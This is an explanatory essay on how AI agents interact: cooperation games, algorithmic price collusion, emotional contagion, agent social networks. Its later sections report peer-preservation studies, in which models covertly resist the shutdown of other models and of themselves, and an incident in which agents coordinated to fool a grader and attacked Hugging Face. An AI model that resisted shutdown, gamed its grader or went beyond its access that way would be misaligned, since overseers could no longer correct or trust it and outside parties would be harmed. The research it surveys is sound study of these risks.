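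An informal experiment with a more recent model also went badly. In September 2026 the blogger snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared pool of tokens, the units of text they needed to keep running, and told them to live as long as possible (*The agents, they just want to talk*). In one run they raced to claim the pool but later began sending each other notes and collaborating. In another, with smaller personal budgets and signed messages, they discovered that they could take each other's tokens, which was originally a bug in the code, and one agent took 1,750 from another. These are anecdotes, and too much changed between the runs to show what caused the difference.

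### Does reasoning make models selfish?

*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that these models often contributed less to a common project than ordinary models did.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. When all seven share one pool, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, but the group gains 0.6. So each agent does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

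Before contributing, agents could join a group with sanctions. Its members received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the other member one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

The researchers based this game on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, which makes it one of the few close comparisons with people. The people played in larger groups, though, and for twice as many rounds.

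| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 0.08 |
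| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models. One model contributed about as much as people did, and the rest contributed less. To enforce cooperation, people punished more than they rewarded, while every model mostly rewarded. This may leave models more exposed to a determined free-rider, who loses only the rewards.

The data don't show that reasoning itself causes selfishness. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's training could explain the gap. And o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, though the highest reasoning setting had only one run. In later work by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-round games with or without reasoning, which also weakens the case that reasoning is the cause.

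Current reasoning models also cooperate more with partners who have a good reputation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 61.9 with these partners and 41.5 with partners who had a bad reputation. The partner's behavior during the game had a much larger effect than reputation did.

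Other models cooperate even when it achieves nothing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested agents that could contribute to prevent a loss to the whole group. The researchers scripted some partners so that any contribution would be wasted. No model adapted by contributing nothing, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

### When helping is free

Sharing a document with a colleague takes almost no effort, so even a selfish agent has no reason to refuse. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, recreated this situation in a game for ten copies of a model. Each copy had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. Asking and sharing were free, and the instructions told each copy to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple script completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking, sharing and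 submitting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information, and they found that poorly performing models explicitly reasoned about withholding in their private notes.

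The results for o3-mini suggest that unwillingness to share doesn't fully explain the low scores. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but when the system made the requests, its score fell from 50% to 17%. More requests shouldn't lower the score of a model that is willing to share. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, and perhaps o3 too. Still, a small bonus for sharing improved the performance of the models that had withheld information, so incentives were probably part of the problem.

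### Playing against a copy

People almost never play against someone who thinks exactly as they do, but agents often will. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two models contributed points to a common pool over 20 rounds. The researchers told each model that its partner was either "another AI agent" or the same model as itself. In the first two studies, telling a model that it was playing against itself was a lie.

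In the first study, models told to be selfish contributed 2 to 3 points more, out of 10, when they were also told they were playing themselves, while models told to favor the common good contributed less. Most of these differences shrank to below one point when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the partner's name. In a third study, four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when they were told they were copies. So a partner's name can raise or lower contributions, depending on the wording of the instructions.

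Current models make better use of the information, at least when copies need to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and had them play a single round without communicating. They scored each result from 0, the worst outcome that standard game theory predicts for two identical players, to 1, the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1 in fewer, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in three, including the prisoner's dilemma.

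Being alike hurts agents when they need to do different things. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded choosing different actions, where −1 is the worst possible outcome. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a task in which two copies of a model must pick up eight balls but get nothing if they reach for the same one. Both copies pick the red ball as the obvious choice and collide, then both switch to the blue ball to avoid each other and collide again. With randomness turned off, the copies never finished the task, even when the researchers called one "Leader" and the other "Follower".

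Choosing at random helps when the two copies need different balls, since random picks from eight balls differ seven times out of eight, but it stops them from reliably choosing the same ball when a task requires it. Yuan and colleagues got much better results by asking each agent to divide the work for the whole team based on what both agents could see, then take the part that matched its role. Across their tasks, the success rate was 99.6% with this method, compared with 71.1% when agents tried to predict each other.

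Similarity does less to encourage cooperation in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues found that telling models how alike they were did little to increase cooperation when more than two played. Sinishaw and colleagues found that smaller models coordinated much worse in teams than in pairs.

### How groups settle on conventions

Larger groups can still come to agree if they interact repeatedly, even without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with a *naming game*:

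1. The experimenters pair up agents at random from a group of, for example, 24.
2. Each agent picks a name from the same short list, without seeing its partner's choice.
3. If the names match, both gain points. Otherwise both lose points.
4. Each agent remembers only its last few rounds. It doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.
5. The experimenters form new pairs and repeat.

At first, several names are about equally common, until one happens to get slightly ahead. Agents that use it match more often, so they keep using it, and others switch to it. Before long nearly everyone uses the same name, although no agent saw the whole group or tried to lead it. Groups of Llama models and of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents all reached a convention this way.

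The groups also favored some names over others, even where individual agents had no preference. A small difference in how agents react to failure can cause this. Suppose agents with no memory choose between Q and M equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that said Q repeats it 60% of the time, and an agent that said M switches to Q 60% of the time. That gives Q a lead, which later rounds amplify. A developer who tested each agent alone, before it had any history, would find no bias.

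A committed minority can overturn a convention. The researchers added agents that always used a different name from the established one. The share of such agents needed to change the convention ranged from about 2% to about 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which name was already established. In the most easily swayed groups, someone controlling a handful of agents could change what all the others did. The names in this game are arbitrary, though, and agents would presumably resist more if they had a reason to prefer the old convention.

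### Cooperation at customers' expense

Cooperation isn't always good for everyone. Two competing sellers, for example, face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. If they cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn to do this without any agreement or communication. Each program keeps a table of estimates. For every combination of prices that the two sellers might have charged last time, the table lists how much profit each possible new price should bring in the long run. The program usually picks the price with the best estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it chose:

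new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how heavily it weights future profit. The formula has no term for cooperation, or even for a competitor.

After enough practice, two such programs charged well above the competitive price. Their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The effect was weaker with more sellers but did not disappear.

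High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperating, much as a patient player does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The main objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this. At one price change an hour, 100,000 periods take more than 11 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learned there might not work against a different competitor in a real market.

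This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, because they start with a lot of knowledge about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The agents were told to seek high long-run profit, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, and some of their notes discussed avoiding a price war. When they were also told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, they set lower prices, but still above the competitive level. A seller could therefore end up with a colluding agent because of how the instructions were worded, without intending it.

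These markets were still much simpler than real ones. They had only a few sellers and steady demand, no new competitor could enter, and the sellers usually ran the same program. Real sellers have different costs from their rivals and can't always tell whether their sales fell because of a competitor or the weather. Such differences generally make collusion harder.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied after pricing software became widely available there. Where two stations competed only with each other, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software, but not if only one had. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices, and couldn't see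 how the programs worked.

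## Is there anything like empathy between machines?

The pricing programs in the previous section kept each other's profits high, but only because each earned more that way. Cooperation is therefore poor evidence of empathy. Better evidence would differ for each kind of empathy.

### Knowing what another agent thinks

Cognitive empathy is the easiest kind to test, and language models do well at it when the other party is a person. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave 11 models tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4o scored 80% on a test of which emotion a situation would cause, compared with 71% for psychology students. But on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, it scored 14, while students averaged about 45. Five models scored zero, possibly only because they declined to answer. These are old models, and the questionnaire records only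 what a model writes about itself.

When one machine judges what another feels, nobody has a known correct answer to check the judgment against. A test can still check whether it understands what the other machine knows, what it is trying to do and what it will do next. Predicting a copy of itself correctly shows little, because the machine can simply work out what it would do itself. A fair test needs a partner with different training, information or instructions.

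### Sharing another agent's feeling

Affective empathy requires an agent to be in a state that matches another's, to be in it because of the other, and to keep track of whose state it was first. A sympathetic message is not evidence that its sender meets any of these conditions.

Researchers can look inside the model instead. *Section 5* summarizes the welfare chapter of the 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had the model process invented stories about emotions and recorded the internal pattern for each emotion. They then measured how strongly each pattern appeared in other situations. The patterns were more positive when the model answered questions about its own circumstances than when it answered distressed users. No other model they tested showed this difference.

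So at least one model's internal activity differs depending on whether a situation is its own or someone else's, a distinction that affective empathy would require. But the other party was a human user, and the two sets of prompts differed in more than whose situation they described. To test empathy between machines, a researcher could give one agent another agent's account of repeatedly failing at a task, then give it the same account as a record of its own work. If the agent has affective empathy, a pattern of distress should appear both times, along with some internal difference that marks whose distress it is. Even this result would show only that the agent has a state that works somewhat like an emotion, not that it feels anything.

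### Catching alarm from a neighbour

Emotional contagion requires less than empathy, because the receiver doesn't have to know whose feeling it is. An experimenter can test for it by changing one agent's mood and seeing whether other agents' moods change in the same way.

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, did this in July with simulated crowds of 10 to 26 people. A language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played each person. Every agent had a personality and an emotional state made up of two numbers, one for how pleasant the state was and one for how agitated. Each agent repeated the following steps about every three seconds:

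1. A program describes in words what nearby agents are visibly doing, including their faces, gestures, movements and sounds.
2. The model chooses new values for the two numbers, and also chooses the agent's own outward behaviour.
3. The program moves the agent's state halfway towards the new values.

No rule copies an emotion from one agent to another, and no agent can see another's numbers.

In the clearest experiment, 26 agents stood in a long lane, and Durupinar started four of them, at one end, in a panic. Alarm spread along the lane at about one metre per second. Within 12 metres of the source, 97% of agents became alarmed at some point. That share fell to 69%, 31%, 21% and 15% in the next four 12-metre stretches. When Durupinar hid the agents' expressions from each other, the share of readings that showed alarm fell from 60% to 9%, so the alarm spread through what agents perceived.

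Some of this may have been sensible caution rather than contagion. Agents that noticed someone shielding themselves or pointing in alarm were alarmed 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those that noticed a frightened face. In their written reasoning, they tended to treat a frightened face as a sign of that person's own feelings and a shielding gesture as a sign of danger nearby. Even an agent with no emotions would have reason to be careful if everyone around it were taking cover.

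In another experiment, agents fled a building and then waited in a safe area. The alarmed share of the crowd rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at about 22% on average instead of dying out. A simple model of epidemics shows how this can happen. Let *I* be the share of agents who are alarmed, β the rate at which alarm passes between agents, and γ the rate at which agents calm down. Then

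rate of change of *I* = β*I*(1 − *I*) − γ*I*

This is zero when *I* = 1 − γ/β. If alarm spreads faster than agents calm down, some of the crowd is always alarmed, because an agent that has calmed down can become alarmed again. The model fits only roughly, since no single pair of rates reproduces both the early peak and the later level. Individual runs also varied, ending with anywhere from none to 76% of the crowd alarmed.

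#### A calm minority

Durupinar also replaced two or four of the 24 agents in the building with calm, organized and sociable ones that called out reassurance almost constantly. Among the other agents, visible signs of alarm appeared in 46% of readings with no calm agents, 40% with two and 31% with four. Their emotional states changed less, and with four calm agents, 69% of readings were in the panic range, down from 77%. Durupinar suggests that signs of alarm may outweigh signs of reassurance when an agent perceives both, as bad news often outweighs good news for people.

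#### A different model

When GPT-4o mini played the crowd in the lane, the four agents that were supposed to start the panic showed signs of alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% with Gemini. The other agents therefore had almost no alarm to catch, and none of them panicked in any of 20 runs. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini responded with strong alarm to a description of a frightened crowd, so it might still catch alarm from more expressive neighbours.

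Durupinar warns that the findings "should not be interpreted as evidence that LLM agents experience emotions". The design supports this warning, because the prompt told each model to role-play a person in a crowd and asked it for an emotion every time. The readings therefore describe characters the models were writing, which doesn't show that the models felt those emotions. The readings also depended heavily on the personality in the prompt. After an ambiguous alarm, with nobody panicking at the start, 30% of readings were in the panic range in a crowd of fairly stable characters, compared with 92% in a very neurotic crowd.

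### Moods on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gathered the posts and comments of 148,000 agents from the site's first month, up to the end of February. A language model labelled the emotion in these texts and in texts from Reddit, and marked those that were hostile towards another user.

Agents expressed more joy and trust than people. People's writing was more often neutral and, especially in comments, more often angry. Agents and people wrote hostile posts at similar rates, but people wrote hostile comments much more often. Most of the agents' hostile comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral.

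Feng and colleagues see this as restraint, but posts on Moltbook were usually met with silence. About two thirds of all posts got no comments, and only 0.5% of the conversations included a reply to a reply. Developers also train models to write politely, which could explain much of the joy and trust.

Hostility did come in clusters. Under a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile early comment, the figure was 25.9%, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The paper calls this contagion, but a divisive topic could produce a hostile post and hostile comments without any agent affecting another. Adding a hostile first comment to a random half of similar threads could test this. People may also have started some of the hostility, since a study by Li, which Feng and colleagues cite, found that people had set off many of the site's viral episodes.

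### Two Claudes in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a strange example of two agents' moods converging. When two instances of the model talked for long enough, they tended to move on to gratitude and mysticism, and then to spiral emojis and very short lines about everything becoming one. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. *Claude 4*, a summary of the card, reports that this happened in 90% to 100% of open-ended conversations between instances.

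It also happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the tests gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended in something like Buddhist verse.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, interviewer Jake Eaton describes this as a feedback loop. Such a loop can occur without feelings. If each reply is 10% warmer than the message it answers, the conversation is about 17 times as warm after 30 replies. Two copies have the same bias, so neither pulls the conversation back as a person usually would, even if only from embarrassment or a need to leave.

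The setup may also have contributed to the long spirals, some of which may have happened only because the software kept prompting for another reply. When Anthropic let Claude end conversations, Claude ended those with itself at turn 7 on average.

Anthropic showed the transcripts to Claude and asked it to interpret them. Claude said they showed positive, joyous states, if there was any experience at all. This is weak evidence, because it comes from the same model that wrote the transcripts. Anthropic considers it unclear whether a model's expressions of emotion are connected to any experience.

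Later models do this less. According to *Section 5*, Mythos Preview showed less spiritual behaviour than the models just before it. In simulated conversations, unlike Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, it didn't become more negative from turn to turn, and it didn't mirror the mood of distressed users. So a tendency to mirror is not a fixed feature of language models, and developers may be able to strengthen or weaken it through training. To find out whether one agent influences the other or both simply drift the same way, researchers could pair Opus 4 with a model that doesn't drift when it talks to itself.

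### Building concern into an agent

Empathic concern is a motive to act for someone else's good. Designers can build in something with a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a program gets a numerical reward for its results and learns to do whatever raises that reward. A designer who wants agent A to take account of agent B can add some of B's points to A's reward:

A's reward = A's points + *w* × B's points

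The weight *w* sets how much B's points count to A. If *w* is 0, A is selfish, and if *w* is 1, A values B's points as much as its own.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, A's reward is then:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **A defects** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 3 + 3*w* is greater than 5, which means *w* is above 2/3. If B defects, A does better by cooperating when 5*w* is greater than 1 + *w*, which means *w* is above 1/4.

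Suppose both agents have the same weight. If it is below 1/4, both defect, as selfish agents do. If it is above 2/3, both cooperate whatever they expect the other to do, so they get 3 points each even if they play only once.

With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent earns more by doing the opposite of the other. If *w* is 0.5 and B cooperates, A's reward is 5 for defecting and 4.5 for cooperating. If B defects, A's reward is 1.5 for defecting and 2.5 for cooperating. Either one agent exploits the other, or both choose at random and cooperate two thirds of the time. Moderate concern therefore makes cooperation more common but doesn't guarantee it.

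An agent that gives weight to its partner's points is easy to exploit if the partner is selfish. If A gives B's points a weight of 0.8 and B counts only its own, A cooperates and B defects, so A gets no points and B gets 5. A's reward is still 0.8 × 5 = 4, but it would be only 1.8 if A defected too, so A does better by continuing to cooperate. A designer who expects selfish partners could make the weight depend on how the partner behaves.

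Training an agent on a shared reward doesn't guarantee that it will learn to care about the other agent's points. It may just learn habits that happened to raise both scores during training. People often give language models the goal in words instead, which guarantees even less. Yadav and colleagues told ten copies of a model to maximize the group's total revenue, which amounts to a weight of 1 on the others' revenue, and copies of o3 still withheld information.

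An experimenter can estimate an agent's weight by varying how many points another agent gains when it gives up one of its own. An agent with weight *w* will give up a point to give another agent *b* points if *w* × *b* is greater than 1. An agent that does this when the other would gain 4 points, but not when the other would gain 2, has a weight between 1/4 and 1/2. The agents must be anonymous and never meet again, or giving might be a way to get something in return.

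Even a high weight could come from a rule such as "be generous" rather than from concern. The experimenter could test for this by changing the game so that extra points hurt the recipient. An agent that acts for the other's good should then stop giving.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

The best-known example of apparent concern between machines is *peer-preservation*, in which a model acts to keep another model from being shut down, although nobody designed or told it to. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes do this and named the behavior in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

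The researchers tested eight models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). In six scenarios set at a fictional AI company, a model had an ordinary job, such as assessing another model's work or managing files on a server. If it did the job as instructed, the other model would be shut down. It learned about the other model and their past work together from documents or stored notes, and in some versions also from its instructions.

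All eight models resisted the shutdown of a peer, at rates that varied a lot between models and scenarios and reached 99%. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that most of the models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is easier to deal with because the user knows about it and can overrule it.

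The researchers gave each peer a record of past conduct with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected some they recognized as uncooperative.

Models also resisted their own shutdown more when they knew about a peer. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro resisted 31% of the time on average with a peer and 1% without one. In a separate experiment with four models, Yang found in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that the rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yang also found a pattern of full compliance, so not every model resists in every setup.

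The wording of the prompts is an obvious possible explanation. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped resisting their own shutdown when prompts no longer stressed how important the goal was. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the goal's importance.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, repeated the work with five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected a peer more if that peer had a better record. The rates were within 10 percentage points of the original for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but more than 20 points off for Gemini 3 Flash. When the original team ran Gemini 3 Flash again, their results had changed too, perhaps because of an update by Google. The replication also gives its sample as 50 runs per condition in one place and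 100 in another. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

These are all laboratory results, although agents also took unauthorized steps to help their peers in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face.

### Why would a model protect a peer?

Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know. There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one could be true. A model could, for instance, have picked up an aversion to harm from human stories. But they make different predictions:

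| Explanation | Models should protect peers less if |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human stories | further training includes many stories in which AI systems calmly accept shutdown |
| Role-play | the situation looks like real work rather than a plot |
| General aversion to harm | the shutdown is harmless, for example because the peer restarts tomorrow with its memory intact |
| Instrumental reasoning | the peer can never be useful to them again |
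| Something felt | the shutdown is harmless, as with an unfelt aversion |

The most informative result so far comes from the LessWrong replication, which replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score and kept everything else the same. Across the four models tested, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI peer. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the original team had suggested either "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication favours the general aversion over loyalty to machines in particular, though its samples could have been too small to detect a slight difference.

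Imitation would explain the result about people just as well, because human stories are full of people who cover for a colleague. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai makes a similar point in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), noting that models learn from human data and that people tend to be protective. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on different invented documents, the method Kumar and colleagues used to change models' expectations about users.

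The replication tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its later training. The total rate of resistance hardly changed (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%), although the kinds of resistance did. If the resistance came from an aversion to harm that safety training had overextended, one might expect the rate to rise as training went on. The model couldn't use tools before the first of these stages, so nobody could test whether the tendency existed earlier.

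Instrumental reasoning would explain why models favour cooperative peers, which are more useful to keep, but it doesn't easily explain why they protect uncooperative ones. An aversion to harm would explain that protection. On its own, though, it doesn't explain why a peer's past behaviour matters, unless models, like many people, are more reluctant to harm those who have treated them well. An experimenter could separate gratitude from usefulness by giving a model two peers, one that was helpful but will never work with it again and one that was unhelpful but has information it needs.

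The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they have anything like empathy. Gemini 3 Flash resisted its own shutdown, saying in part that its peer would "lose its partner", which sounds like concern. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 runs that involved resistance, the model noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going against them. But a model's written reasons may not have caused its behaviour, and in the replication another language model classified the reasoning.

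Role-play is hard to rule out. Some critics told Axios that the models may have recognized a simulation, and a colleague facing deletion is a familiar plot. The original team also ran some scenarios in software that companies use for real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often resisted. This only partly answers the critics, because the situation was still invented. Recognizing a test could also make a model behave better. In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect peers less, and one suggested reason is that they are better at noticing tests. If so, a low rate of peer protection in tests would also be unreliable evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

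No behavioural result could show that a model feels something for its peer, because an unfelt aversion to harm could produce the same behaviour. If researchers weakened a model's internal pattern for distress and the model then protected its peers less, that would show that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, as distress does in people, but not that the model feels distress.

Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected that the study treats models too much like people. He thinks "models are just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better. Yujin Potter replied that the name describes an outcome, not a motive. That is fair, but "peer" may still be too narrow, since models in the replication protected human employees about as much as they protected other models.

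Song answers such doubts by arguing that the practical problem is the same whatever the cause, because people can't rely on a monitor that protects the model it is monitoring. This is right about the risk, but the remedy depends on the cause. If models resist because they treat shutdown as a serious harm, a developer could try telling them that it is reversible, but if they are acting out a story, telling them this might change the story without stopping the resistance.

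## What happens when agents form groups of their own?

Researchers usually study small groups of agents in situations designed for the study. During 2026, much larger groups formed outside these studies. Some formed on social networks that people had built for agents. In others, agents found ways to talk to each other even though their developer had meant to keep them apart.

### Social networks for agents

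Moltbook works like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. A person registers an agent and gives it instructions, and the agent visits the site about every half hour.

People have posted on Moltbook anyway. At first the site had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and the journalist Reece Rogers got in by copying the commands that agents use. In February, it began asking posters to solve a garbled maths puzzle that a language model can read faster than a person, but a person can have a model solve it. Even when an agent does write a post, its owner may have told it what to say. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average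 of 88 each.

De Marzo's team collected most of the site's activity up to October 6, including 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents. They left out the fewer than 1% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the stored comments. They argue that there was too much activity for people to have steered every exchange. That is a fair defence of the overall statistics, but a person could still have written any particular post, for example to make a screenshot go viral.

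The agents' activity resembles that of people online in several ways. A few posts attract enormous discussions, while more than half get no comments. Discussions grow at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the age of the post, as on Twitter. Attention may be even more concentrated than among people. An analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

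Upvotes also relate differently to the size of a discussion. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, average upvotes are proportional to

(number of comments)⁰·⁷⁹

so ten times as many comments bring about 6.2 times as many upvotes, and a hundred times as many bring about 38 times. A general reluctance to upvote wouldn't explain this, because it would lower the count for small and large discussions alike and leave the exponent at 1. De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, contentious topics, and the possibility that upvotes stop arriving before comments do. They have no explanation yet.

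Some of the resemblances to people may be superficial. On both sites, discussions with long chains of replies tend to have few comments at each level. On Moltbook, this is because the chains hardly grow as discussions gain comments. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain typically has three comments, and a hundredfold increase in comments makes it only about 1.6 times as long.

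The researchers warn that a false claim could spread widely through the site's few very popular accounts. In a network with such extreme hubs, a claim can keep spreading even if agents drop it faster than they pass it on. The researchers didn't follow an actual rumour, so this is a prediction based on the network's shape.

The number of agents active on Moltbook each week has also fallen by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000. Agents only visit while someone is running them, so the fall probably has more to do with their owners' interest than with the agents.

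Hidden human authors are less of a problem on Chirper.ai, a network similar to X, because the site itself prompts the agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that each agent has a personality, usually based on a backstory, and a memory of its past actions. The site repeatedly prompts the agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, searching, replying or following another agent.

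*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (2025) compares more than 65,000 LLM-driven agents, with 7.7 million posts, to over 117,000 people on Mastodon, with 16 million posts. It looks at how the two groups differ in posting behavior and abusiveness. These differences could come partly from the sites' different rules and audiences. Moltbook and Reddit make a closer comparison because their designs are so similar.

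*An Empirical Study* covers about 32,000 Chirper.ai agents over a year. Like people, the agents tended to be connected to similar agents and influenced each other. Their toxic posts followed different patterns from people's.

### The Hugging Face incident

People put the agents on Moltbook and Chirper.ai, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into software through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use didn't let them reach the data.

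Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

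The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so the published account may make them look kinder or better organized than they were. The investigators couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the participants. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

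The group's first message was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD!", which shows how the model writes about such a discovery but not that it felt anything.

Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the data they were supposed to bring back. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the data. They set out together to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

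OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had, so the whole project was based on a shared mistake. Working together made them far more able to act on their belief about the scorer, but didn't correct it.

### Names, assignments and rules

Most agents named themselves after their tasks. The one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the number of the weakness. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task arrived and chose the name PHASEONE[big] to avoid confusion. OpenAI removed the last part of this name from the published report. Other agents that shared a task added letters to their names to tell each other apart, as in 23619B and 23619E.

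PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to a newcomer, PHASEONE[big], because the newcomer had a much larger computing budget and could continue the work for longer. PHASEONE[big] then became one of the main organizers, though nobody had appointed it. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Other agents later coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to separate "lanes".

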